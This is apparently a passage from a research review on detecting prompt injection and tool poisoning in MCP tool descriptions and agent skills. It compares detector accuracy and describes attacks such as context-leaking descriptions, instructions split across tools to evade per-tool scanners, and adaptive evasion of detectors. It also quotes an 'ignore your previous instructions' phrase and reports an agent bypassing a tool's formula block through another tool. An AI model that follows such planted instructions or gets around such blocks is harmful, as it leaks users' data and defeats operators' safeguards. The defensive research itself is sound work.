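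Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction. Outside a test set, most tools are harmless. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, cite a scan that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 sampled MCP servers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 descriptions are poisoned and the error rates from the 503-tool test still apply:

| Detector | Poisoned descriptions caught | Harmless descriptions flagged | Accuracy |
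|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | 10 of 10 | 904 of 990 | 9.6% |
| PromptArmor | about 4 of 10 | about 16 of 990 | 97.8% |
| No detector at all | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99.0% |

PromptArmor's accuracy now looks excellent, but passing every description unchecked would score higher. The same effect inflated the accuracy of the pattern rules that Mattsson and colleagues tested. The rules scored 69.0% even though they missed 38 of 48 poisoned descriptions, and passing everything would have scored 66.2%.

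### The 400-description test

Detectors missed attacks even more often in *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four of them on 200 malicious and 200 harmless descriptions. The malicious descriptions aimed to make an agent give the tool part of its runtime context. The paper reports separate results for three targets: the user's prompt, the conversation history and the list of installed tools. The fourth detector was the description check in MCPScan, a scanner from Ant Group.

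| Detector | Malicious descriptions missed | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% to 100% | 1% to 2% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% to 1% |
| PromptArmor | 97% to 100% | 0% |
| MCPScan, description check | 100% | 1% |

Each range covers the three targets. The low false positive rates here are not evidence of good detection, because a detector that flags nothing also raises no false alarms.

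Both studies tested PromptArmor and DataSentinel, which did considerably worse here than on the 503 tools. Jia and colleagues say the detectors missed attacks because they rely on explicit malicious instructions or suspicious wording, which these descriptions do not contain. This is a harder test than Song and colleagues' set, where the attacker's instruction is separate text added to an honest description.

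*Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) found a similar contrast within a single experiment. MCP-Guard, which combines pattern rules, a trained classifier and a language model, flagged 100% of the descriptions from one attack and no more than 6.36% of those from the others. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report that MCP-Guard's developers had measured 96.01% accuracy for its trained classifier on their own data. *Spoofing the Toolbox* also tested PromptLocate, a detector meant to find the injected part of a text. It flagged every harmless tool description, a false positive rate even higher than the zero-shot classifier's 91.3%.

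### Classifiers trained on tool descriptions

General-purpose detectors might fail because their developers trained them on material other than tool descriptions. Mattsson and colleagues trained classifiers on tool descriptions, and three of these classifiers made no mistakes on the 142 descriptions that had defeated Cisco's rules.

Mattsson and colleagues collected harmless descriptions from public repositories, including servers maintained by Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian, and checked each by hand. With the malicious ones, they had 1,440 descriptions. They set aside a tenth for the test and added paraphrases to the rest by translating descriptions into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Korean and back into English. The three successful classifiers were BERT, an older Google language model that they adapted to the task; a neural network that reads text in both directions; and a support vector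 classifier, a much simpler method that uses word frequencies. Without the extra training, BERT missed 46 of the 48 malicious descriptions, so the training clearly helped.

But the classifier may have learned only to tell two collections apart, because every malicious description, in training and in the test, came from *MCPTox* and every harmless one came from elsewhere. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers would struggle with an attack worded very differently, and that a perfect score may mean the task was easy. The success of the word-frequency method also suggests that it was.

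They also measured which words influenced BERT most. "Must", "should" and "will" pushed the verdict towards malicious, while "get", "about" and "details" pushed it towards harmless. "Delete" and "execute" were not among the most influential words. A classifier that relies on these words could easily flag a harmless description, such as the one for Hasan and colleagues' reasoning tool, and miss a poisoned one that contains no orders.

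Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a shortcut of this kind when they audited the test data for CASCADE, their own detector. About two-thirds of the 5,000 records consisted of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone was enough to tell whether the record was malicious. When they tested the same texts without wrappers, the share of malicious texts CASCADE caught fell from 98.0% to 86.0%, and the share of harmless texts it flagged rose from 3.2% to 21.2%.

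Their audit also showed that a published error rate can look low because it leaves out cases referred to a person. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, its false positive rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.51% if only blocks did, but it referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person. When they added a local language model to review uncertain cases, it reviewed 32.6% of requests and took about 2.5 seconds for each. It changed 1,492 referrals to blocks, but with referrals counted as alarms, neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate changed.

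Testing on new material can quickly expose an overfitted detector. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a check for abrupt changes in writing style that scored perfectly on a benchmark built alongside it. On a new set of 50 business documents, it caught none of the 30 that were poisoned. Together, the check, pattern rules and another detector caught 22 of the 30.

### Newer guard models

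The newest guard models do considerably better than the findings above suggest, at least on tool results. Liu tested fifteen detectors, from classifiers released in 2023 to models released in 2026 for agents. The best detector caught 82.2% of injections on one agent benchmark and 100% on another, with almost no false alarms.

AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks that simulate agents' work, include the correct tool calls for each task. To make sure the harmless examples were harmless, Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned, which gave 339 harmless results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then placed known attacks in the simulated data, ran the calls again and labelled any result that had changed as injected. The attacks for AgentDojo came from the benchmark itself. τ-bench has none, so Liu put attacks from another benchmark into product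 names, which an outside seller could write.

To compare detectors fairly, Liu chose each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in the set. The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The last two columns give the share of harmless results flagged at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | Harmless τ-bench results flagged |
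|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor (2026) | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger (2025) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller (2025) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
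| PIGuard (2025) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

Meta's first Prompt Guard, from 2024, caught 9.5% of AgentDojo attacks and 2.9% of τ-bench attacks under the same conditions, far fewer than either version of Prompt Guard 2 did.

The table also shows that a detector's score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The agreement was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. False positive rates were more consistent, with an agreement of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks.

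Training data explains part of this. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 texts from BIPIA. It also contains 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu placed in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results carrying an attack from its training set and 55.8% of those carrying other attacks, so training on an attack did not help once the surrounding text had changed. Liu found none of the attacks from the three test sets in the public data used to train Horizon-Labs, but those data did include instructions planted in documents and tool results. Liu concludes that a detector works best on inputs in the same form as its training data.

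### From tool results to tool descriptions

Liu did not test tool descriptions, and there are reasons to expect lower scores on them. A harmless tool result is usually a record, a list or a confirmation, so an instruction inside it is out of place, whereas a harmless description may contain ten instructions. By Liu's argument, a guard model trained on tool results may also not do well on descriptions.

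Many of the attacks in AgentDojo also address the model openly, in the style of "ignore your previous instructions". *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested guard models on a subtler case, a harmless-sounding instruction embedded in an ordinary document. On a scale from 0 to 1, ProtectAI v2 scored it 0.070, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model 0.005 and the smaller one 0.003. Prompt Guard 2's scores depended mostly on whether the instruction asked for something harmful, but even a harmful embedded instruction scored only 0.072 with the larger model, far below the usual threshold of 0.5.

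Some poisoned descriptions make requests that sound harmless. For instance, a description might ask the agent to pass a user's earlier message to a tool, which is often what an agent should do. A detector that looks for harmful content has little to detect there, which may be one reason PromptGuard missed nearly everything in Jia and colleagues' test.

Liu's results on BIPIA point to a similar weakness. One group of BIPIA attacks contains instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these attacks. The first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other method in the comparison caught more than 20%.

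A detector may do better if it can see the user's request. Liu also gave two general-purpose models that request along with the tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At the 1% setting, Qwen2.5-7B caught 57.4% of AgentDojo attacks and 54.3% of τ-bench attacks, and Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% and 78.3%. These rates are respectable for models with no special training, though below those of Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender. But when Liu gave the user's request to Sheltron, a small classifier, its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. A check that runs when a user installs a tool can't use the request, because the user hasn't made one yet.

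Changing the format of the text is an easier improvement, though in Liu's tests it mainly reduced false alarms. On the AgentDojo test set, PIGuard flagged 20.0% of harmless results in their original format and 6.7% after Liu removed the field names around the values, while it caught about as many attacks as before. Even without the field names, it caught only 3.0% of attacks when the threshold was set for 1% false positives. Sheltron, which lets the operator declare where a text comes from, flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench results with a generic label and 4.4% when Liu labelled them as tool results. An MCP tool's entry also surrounds its description with field names and a schema, so an operator should test a detector on the exact text it will receive.

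Liu's detection rates are upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed and public. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can evade it more often. In a small trial by Munirathinam, a detector that compares new text with known attacks at first caught 19 of 20 attempts, but caught none of 20 once the attacker took its matching rules into account.

False positive rates do not depend on the attacker, and an operator can measure them by running the detector on the descriptions of trusted tools. The rate for a single description understates the disruption, because an agent usually has many tools. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless descriptions and its errors are independent, an agent with 20 harmless tools has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. At 1%, the chance is still 18%. Liu found the same effect with tool results. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless results from AgentDojo,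 but 59.8% of the tasks had at least one flagged result. One flagged result was a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password, which PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00.

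## Comparing a description with the tool's code

A detector that reads only a tool's description has to infer from the wording whether an instruction belongs there, but one that also reads the tool's code can check the instruction against it. If a description tells the model to read a private file and nothing in the code uses that file, the instruction probably serves some purpose other than the tool's function. Song and colleagues built a method on this idea and tested it on the same 503 tools used to test the description-only detectors.

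### Two prompts

The method uses a general-purpose language model, with no special training, and two prompts. The first prompt gives the model the tool's name, its code and any helper functions the code calls. The model then summarises the inputs, operations, side effects and results without relying on the provider's description. The second prompt has the model compare this summary with the description, answer "yes" or "no" to whether they match, and give a reason for any mismatch. Any "no" counts as an alarm, and the model is instructed to answer "no" if the description contains an action or requirement that the summary does not support.

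Suppose the weather tool's code accepts a location, sends it to a weather service and returns the temperature and conditions. The description, "Get current weather information for a location", covers nothing beyond that, so the answer is "yes". If an attacker adds an instruction about an unrelated file to the description, the answer becomes "no", because the code opens no files and nothing in the summary matches the instruction. The model does not have to judge whether the instruction sounds malicious.

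### Results with five models

With Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, the method had an accuracy of 93.8%, a false negative rate of 3.5% and a false positive rate of 12.7%. Its balanced accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 68.8% for PromptArmor, the best of the description-only detectors on that measure. Other models gave very different results:

| Model | Accuracy | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged |
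|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 93.8% | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Phi-4 | 88.3% | 3.7% | 31.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.7% | 56.2% | 15.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 23.1% | 98.1% | 0.8% |

Vicuna-7B, the oldest kind of model in the test, caught 7 of the 377 poisoned tools. It can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so 75 tools were too long for it, and 65 of its replies did not follow the required format. Phi-4 missed only slightly more attacks than Qwen3-14B but wrongly flagged 39 of the 126 harmless tools. All five models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Song and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

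Even the lowest false positive rates here would be a burden in practice. If 10 of 1,000 descriptions were poisoned, the method with Qwen3-14B would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 126 harmless ones. PromptArmor would catch about four and flag about 16 harmless ones.

### The 31 errors

Song and colleagues examined all 31 of Qwen3-14B's errors by hand and counted 15 false alarms and 16 misses. In 14 of the false alarms, the description included an elaborate function, such as a detailed analysis, but the code in the test set only formatted or simulated a result. The model correctly detected these mismatches, but nobody had attacked the tools. In the remaining false alarm, the model alternated between the code and the description until it reached its output limit.

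In 14 of the misses, the checking model overlooked the injected instruction and did not mention it in its reply. In the other two, the instruction partly took over the model, which then failed to produce a readable verdict. Song and colleagues scored unreadable replies as errors. An operator could treat them as alarms instead, which would catch both attacks.

The counts do not quite match the published rates. Fifteen false alarms among 126 harmless tools would be 11.9%, not 12.7%, and 16 misses among 377 poisoned tools would be 4.2%, not 3.5%. The published rates imply 16 false alarms and 13 misses, or 29 errors, but an accuracy of 93.8% requires 31. The balanced accuracy fits if the other two errors were harmless tools that received no readable verdict, but the error analysis describes only one such case. The discrepancy is too small to change how the method ranks against the others.

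### Dishonest code and hidden code

Only Song and colleagues' method reads the code, so its higher scores could come from better reasoning or simply from having more information. The zero-shot classifier, running on Qwen3-8B, flagged 91.3% of harmless tools from their descriptions alone. When the same model compared descriptions with code, it flagged 9.5% of harmless tools, though it missed 7.4% of the poisoned ones. The prompts also differed, but access to the code is the most likely reason for such a large drop in false alarms.

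The method may do worse on descriptions that contain legitimate advice. In its description of `execute_sql`, Google Cloud asks models to prefer its read-only database tool, but the code of `execute_sql` need not contain anything that corresponds to this request. Song and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions can cause false alarms. None of the 15 false alarms they analysed had this cause, possibly because their harmless descriptions contained little such advice.

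A more serious limitation is that Song and colleagues assume the code is honest. They justify this by saying that they study manipulation through text, not conventional malware. But a dishonest provider usually writes both the description and the code, and most of the malicious modifications in King and colleagues' test changed only the server's behaviour. An attacker could also put misleading comments in the code to deceive the model that summarises it, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

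*TRUSTDESC* makes a similar assumption, on the grounds that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools because malware scanners would find it. Evidence from agent skills, which can combine instructions with code, gives some reason to doubt this. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) used code analysis and a language model to examine 49,943 public skills, and predicted multi-stage attack chains in 5.0% of them. Scanning before use can also miss code that stays dormant until later, as *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out. A valid signature does not help, because it proves who published the code without showing what it does.

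A tool whose description openly states its harmful behaviour also passes, since the description matches the code. Song and colleagues accept this because their method checks consistency, not safety. Catching such a tool would require a separate check of whether the user wants what it does.

For some servers, no comparison is possible. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counted 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 (16.0%) offered a remote connection but neither a software package nor a link to source code. Even when source code is published, it is weaker evidence for a remote server, because the user cannot easily confirm that the operator runs the same code.

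### Mismatches without an attacker

Honest developers also write inaccurate descriptions, and several 2026 studies measured how often, using different definitions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, counted only security-relevant behaviour that a skill's description does not cover, and excluded descriptions that were merely less detailed than the code. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, also looked for undisclosed behaviour, but compared a server's code with documents such as its README file. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, counted both undisclosed behaviour and unfulfilled promises, as did Wu and colleagues, who covered 29 kinds of capability. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, included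 contradictions between two documents.

| Study | Material | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 4,556 skills | 9.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | 19,200 MCP tools | 9.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 10,240 MCP servers | about 13% |
| Fan and colleagues | 488 skills from GitHub | 67.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 skills | 80.0% |

Most of these mismatches are probably mistakes. Wu and colleagues attributed 81.1% of those they classified to oversight and 18.9% to malicious intent. In Shi and colleagues' data, the most common type, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code does. The same type of mismatch caused 14 of Song and colleagues' false alarms, so simplified test code does not fully explain those alarms, and an operator who checks real tools can expect many more like them.

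An accidental mismatch can still do harm. Shi and colleagues found a PDF converter that was described as working locally but uploaded the file to an outside service, and a trading tool that was described as asking for the user's approval but placed orders without it. Fan and colleagues ran agents on 49 tasks built around mismatches in skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because it followed the faulty material in 30% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 12%.

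The problems a comparison can find depend on whether it looks for claims missing from the code or behavior missing from the description. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a weather tool also stores the cities a user asks about and reports each query to an analytics service. Song and colleagues' rule would probably pass this tool, because the description contains no requirement that the code lacks. Li and colleagues' check has the opposite gap because it ignores anything that the documents claim but the code does not do, so it would miss an instruction added to a description. Cisco has added a code comparison to its MCP scanner, mainly to find undisclosed operations such as network calls and data transfers.

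Shi and colleagues' detector, DCIChecker, covers both directions. It asks a model whether the description and code agree, then asks separately whether they conflict, and uses a third prompt to settle any disagreement. The wording of the question made a large difference on 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand:

| Prompts | Mismatches found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
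| "Do they agree?" only | 47.2% | 95.9% |
| "Do they conflict?" only | 100% | 78.8% |
| Both, with a third to settle disagreements | 97.5% | 96.0% |

The 97.5% figure probably overstates the share of mismatches DCIChecker finds in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, although it passes about eight tools for every one it flags. Five of the 200 passed tools had a mismatch. If that rate holds for all the tools it passed, DCIChecker finds about 83% of mismatches.

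### Combining the comparison with other checks

Song and colleagues propose running a lightweight filter on the descriptions before comparing them with the tools' code. They also suggest repeating the comparison whenever a tool's definition changes.

The filters in the paper's own test would make poor first stages. If only flagged descriptions went on to the comparison, PromptArmor would miss 60.7% of the poisoned ones. The zero-shot classifier would miss none, but only 11 of the 503 tools would skip the comparison.

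The comparison can also help choose which packages should get a more resource-intensive test. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SkillConsist* on 133 skills, 84 of them malicious. An existing scanner selected 57 skills for closer evaluation, which confirmed 42 of the malicious ones. The researchers then had a language model grade the risk of each mismatch their own detector had found, and also evaluated skills with a medium or high grade. These 13 additional evaluations caught 11 more malicious skills, raising the share caught from 50% to 63%. Many mismatches do not indicate an attack, but they were still useful here because they led to further examination rather than an automatic block.

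Results for these detectors depend heavily on what the testers count as a mismatch. The detector built by He and colleagues found 96.5% of the inconsistent skills in their own study. When Meng and colleagues ran an adapted version on popular public skills, it found 0.8% of the inconsistent ones. Most of the mismatches in that test were broken promises or contradictions, which He and colleagues had not designed their detector to find.

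### Writing a new description from the code

*TRUSTDESC* discards the provider's description and generates a new one from the tool's code, which removes the need to decide whether to flag the original. It therefore corrects an honest but inaccurate description without raising an alarm.

The program first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, then follows the calls from there and removes code that the tool can never reach. In one example, a shared search function could filter papers by year, but the tool never passed it a year. If the unreachable code had been left in, a model might have described a feature that users could not use.

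Because an attacker could plant persuasive text in the code, *TRUSTDESC* first deletes all comments, shortens names to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them. A language model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema. To test this new description, an agent carries out tasks based on its claims, another model reads the logs, and *TRUSTDESC* removes claims that prove false. In the first draft for a spreadsheet tool, the model wrote that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test run produced an error, so *TRUSTDESC* corrected the description.

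The test covered 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the generated ones. Generating each description took 25.7 seconds and cost $0.013 with Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 52 seconds and $0.106 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each description is generated once, at installation, but a change in the code would require a new one.

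The generated description can also reveal protections the developer forgot to mention. The spreadsheet tool blocked certain unsafe formulas, but its original description did not mention this. When the tool returned an error, the agent used a different tool to write the same formula. With the generated description, the agent refused the task before calling either tool.

In a test with seven publicly known poisoned descriptions, none of the malicious instructions or biased terms appeared in the replacements. The test was small, and it was easy because the generator works from the code and never uses the poisoned text. In a harder test, a model repeatedly renamed a tool's functions and variables to make the agent more likely to choose it. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the altered tool over an otherwise identical one between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The rate did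 not rise steadily, which *TRUSTDESC* treats as evidence of robustness. But an attacker would keep the most successful version, and the experiment does not show whether the 67.4% was luck or a lasting advantage.

Replacing descriptions could remove useful advice like Google Cloud's, because code shows what a tool does but often not when a model should choose a different one. These tasks may not measure that loss. The method also needs the source code. Of the 20 servers originally sampled for the test, *TRUSTDESC* excluded eight because they were remote or required a paid account.

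## Instructions split across several tools compared with plaintext

Pattern scanners, guard models and code comparisons usually judge one tool at a time. This works much better for plaintext payloads, where the attacker writes the full malicious instruction in one place, than for fragmented payloads, where the attacker splits it across several tools or messages. The agent reads all the parts in one context and can combine them, but a single-tool detector checks only one part at a time.

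### What separate scores leave out

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) call these two kinds of attack single-payload and multi-payload. The distinction depends on the number of inputs the attacker supplies, not the number of steps the agent takes. One web page that sends an agent through ten steps is a single payload, because a detector that reads the page has the whole instruction. Two documents that each supply a necessary part are two payloads, even if the agent finds the second by following the first.

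A company has the same difficulty if it checks each expense claim separately against a $100 limit. Someone can split a $900 purchase into ten claims of $90, and the company can't detect this by checking each claim more carefully, because no single claim shows the total.

Lowering a detector's threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose a detector flags a share *f* of harmless descriptions, its errors are independent, and fragments look no more suspicious to it than harmless text does. For a server with *k* tools, the chance of at least one alarm is

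*1 − (1 − f)^k*,

whether the server is honest or has a fragment in every description. With five tools and a false positive rate of 1%, the chance is 4.9%. If the operator lowers the threshold until the false positive rate reaches 20%, the chance rises to 67.2%. The detector now catches two-thirds of the malicious servers, but it also raises an alarm on two-thirds of the harmless ones, so an alarm says nothing about which kind of server caused it.

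This is the worst case for the defender. Real fragments may contain some odd wording, and a lower threshold would then flag more malicious servers than harmless ones. The benefit of a lower threshold depends on how far the fragments' scores differ from those of ordinary descriptions.

A plaintext attack contains the evidence needed to detect it, so better training can often fix a detector that misses it, as it did for BERT in Mattsson and colleagues' test. Training cannot fix a detector that checks one tool at a time if the evidence appears only when several tools are read together.

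### The published attacks

*ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors reading tool descriptions caught instructions split across several tools less often than instructions in a single tool, and that the split attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. The argument about separate scores predicts the lower detection rate. The size of the difference is less certain, because the evidence comes from four scenarios and two MCP clients, in a benchmark built by the team that designed the attack.

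The 90% figure is not comparable with the 22.9% in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, which used different scenarios and models. The detection result is relative to single-tool attacks, and detectors vary widely in how well they catch those. The four detectors in Jia and colleagues' test missed nearly all of them. Fragmentation therefore removes little protection for an operator who relies on a detector like that, and more for one whose detector works well on plaintext.

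In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on GhostSplice, a disclosure by the ASSET Research Group. In controlled tests with fake credentials and a malicious MCP server already connected, coding agents combined separate pieces of text from the server and leaked data. This second team's result gives the basic finding some support, though neither result shows how often such attacks occur in practice.

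In *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 114 malicious MCP servers and tested them with two host applications and five models. Attacks that split malicious logic across several components of a server often had higher success rates than attacks confined to one. A component is something like a description, a tool's code or its response, so an attack can use several components but only one tool. Checking only descriptions, even every description on the server, could miss part of such an attack.

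### Why the invisible-character result is different

Invisible-character encoding never succeeded in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, but that result does not show that other attacks designed to escape detection also fail. The technique hides an instruction from people and simple scanners by writing it in characters that do not appear on screen, which the model must decode. Fragmentation puts parts of an instruction in different places, whether or not a reader can see them. Chang and colleagues treat visibility, the need for decoding and fragmentation as three separate properties of an attack. A model that fails to decode hidden characters may still combine several pieces of readable text, so the two findings are compatible.

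The defences differ too. A scanner can search a single description for invisible characters, which honest providers have little reason to use, but a fragment of a split instruction written in ordinary words may contain no such sign.

Those failures also do not show that invisible text is safe. Chang and colleagues describe a published demonstration in which Claude read and acted on invisible characters in an agent skill. A different encoding, model or setting can evidently change the result.

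### Test sets with few divided instructions

The evidence is thin partly because most benchmarks contain plaintext attacks. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine prompt injection benchmarks and found mostly single payloads. Multi-payload attacks come mainly from benchmarks designed to study them. One of these, *StepJack*, tests agents that operate a graphical interface, not agents that read tool descriptions. Chang and colleagues also classified six publicly documented attacks on real systems, one of which had multiple payloads.

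A low attack success rate on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to fragmented payloads. Chang and colleagues showed that testing a narrow set of attacks can miss weaknesses. They changed three other properties of the attacks in 40 test cases. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna without added defences resisted all the original attacks, but the altered versions succeeded in 17.5% of cases. With PromptArmor, the success rate was 0% on the originals and 7.5% on the altered versions. They did not vary fragmentation, so how the same defences would handle it remains unknown.

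Missing test cases can also make a useful check look useless. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a scanner with a rule that flags skills that both use encoding and contact an untrusted network address. Its developers expected the rule to catch attacks too spread out for any single pattern to detect. The rule fired 44 times on 270 malicious skills, but only on skills that ordinary patterns had already flagged, so the scanner caught 250 skills with or without it. The collection contained no attacks of the kind the rule was meant to catch, so the result does not show whether the rule is useful.

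### Reading the tools together

The natural response is to give a model all the descriptions an agent will receive and ask whether they contain an instruction when read together. As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have tested this against divided instructions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) include chains of individually harmless tools in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems. For the group of threats that contains these chains, they recommend that the host isolate contexts from one another. This would reduce what a model can combine, but much of an agent's usefulness comes from combining tools.

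The closest test with measured results examines code, not the wording of descriptions. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) built SCAN-MCP to find security flaws that arise when tools on the same server work together. In one of their examples, one tool blocks dangerous commands and another writes files. Each seems reasonable separately, but a user can use the second to get around the first tool's restriction.

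SCAN-MCP first has a language model summarize each tool's behaviour from its code. A model then decides, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the first could supply data to the second or create a condition the second needs. A conventional program links the accepted pairs into chains of up to four tools and keeps only those that run from untrusted input to a potentially harmful operation. Finally, a model proposes a way to demonstrate the flaw. The researchers tried to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment for a sample of servers.

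They compared SCAN-MCP with other methods on 100 servers:

| Method | Flaws involving several tools, confirmed of reported | Flaws in one tool, confirmed of reported |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 19 of 20 | 105 of 130 |
| Language model given the whole repository | 6 of 8 | 58 of 118 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0 of 0 | 70 of 191 |
| Semgrep | 0 of 0 | 27 of 141 |
| Cisco's scanner, code analysis | 0 of 0 | 0 of 2 |

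The last three methods examined tools separately in this test and reported no flaws involving several tools. When Zha and colleagues removed the cross-tool step from SCAN-MCP, it also reported none, while its results for single tools stayed the same. They then repeated the 19 confirmed cases using only the last tool in each chain, and the harmful effect never occurred, which shows that these flaws depended on the combination of tools.

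SCAN-MCP's reports were usually correct (19 of 20), but that figure doesn't measure what share of the flaws it found. A version without its filters confirmed the same 19 and eight more, so the full version found at most 19 of 27, or 70%. The unfiltered version also produced 69 unconfirmed reports of this kind, compared with one for the full version.

None of this shows that SCAN-MCP would find a fragmented payload. Zha and colleagues assume the server is honest and look for flaws an outsider could exploit. Their summaries come from the code, so text an attacker planted in a description could disappear before the cross-tool comparison. They also analyse each server separately, although an agent often reads descriptions from several.

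Their cost measurements suggest that comparing tools in pairs is affordable. A server with *n* tools has *n(n − 1)* ordered pairs, so one with 22 tools needs 462 comparisons, which at the measured rates take about three and a half minutes and cost about $0.19. An agent with 100 tools would need 9,900 comparisons, which would take about 73 minutes and cost about $4. But an instruction may make sense only when three or more parts are combined, and checking every possible group quickly becomes impractical, since 20 tools have more than a million possible groupings. A check for divided instructions would probably have to read the whole set of tools at once.

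### False alarms and diluted attention

A joint scan of many tool descriptions could miss a malicious instruction because of the harmless text around it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) compared a model that scanned a skill's full content with a method that first located suspect passages and then judged those. Of 131 skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious, the full scan caught 81 (62%) and the other method caught 109 (83%). The gap was wider for skills whose malicious content was disguised, where the full scan caught 37 of 82 and the other method caught 68. Long stretches of harmless text apparently made the malicious part easier to miss. Locating suspect passages first may not help when an instruction is split across tools, though, if no single passage looks suspect.

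Checking tools together can also raise alarms about combinations that could cause harm but don't. Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan (a different tool from Ant Group's MCPScan) warns about sets of tools that could together leak data. Huang and colleagues found that these warnings caused some of its false alarms, because the leaks never happened when the tools ran. MCP-Scan flagged 212 of 1,672 public servers (12.7%), and the researchers confirmed none of them as malicious. A warning about a risky combination may still help someone decide which tools to install, but it is weak evidence that a provider has hidden an instruction. Treating every mention of another tool as suspicious would also cause false alarms, because honest descriptions often mention other tools.

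Combining the verdicts of separate detectors does not replace reading the material together. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested malicious-code scanners and prompt-injection defences on agent skills, which can contain both kinds of attack. Flagging a skill when either kind of detector flagged it kept all the false alarms, and the most sensitive tools flagged up to all 4,000 harmless skills. Requiring both kinds to flag it caught less than 6% of malicious skills. Neither rule let any detector examine how a skill's code and text relate to each other. Combining verdicts on separate tool descriptions would have the same limitation.

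Some defences might work without recognizing the split instruction. Song and colleagues' method compares a tool's description with its code, so it could catch a harmless-sounding fragment that the code does not support. *TRUSTDESC*, which replaces the description, could remove a fragment nobody had noticed. But both studies tested only complete malicious descriptions.

Running the server can also expose an attack, but detection depends on the test requests. Huang and colleagues' detector, Connor, calls tools in a simulated host and checks whether their behaviour matches their stated purpose. It caught 91.1% of 134 malicious servers. Because Connor generates its requests for one tool at a time, Huang and colleagues warn that an attack requiring a particular sequence of tools might never start during the scan. They expect better coverage when Connor monitors a real user's session. *Blocking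 at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *ShareLock*, tests an auditor that reads the session's history before each consequential action. However, the paper's definition of a staged attack excludes one that only splits a single instruction.

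## What a reviewer approves and what the model receives

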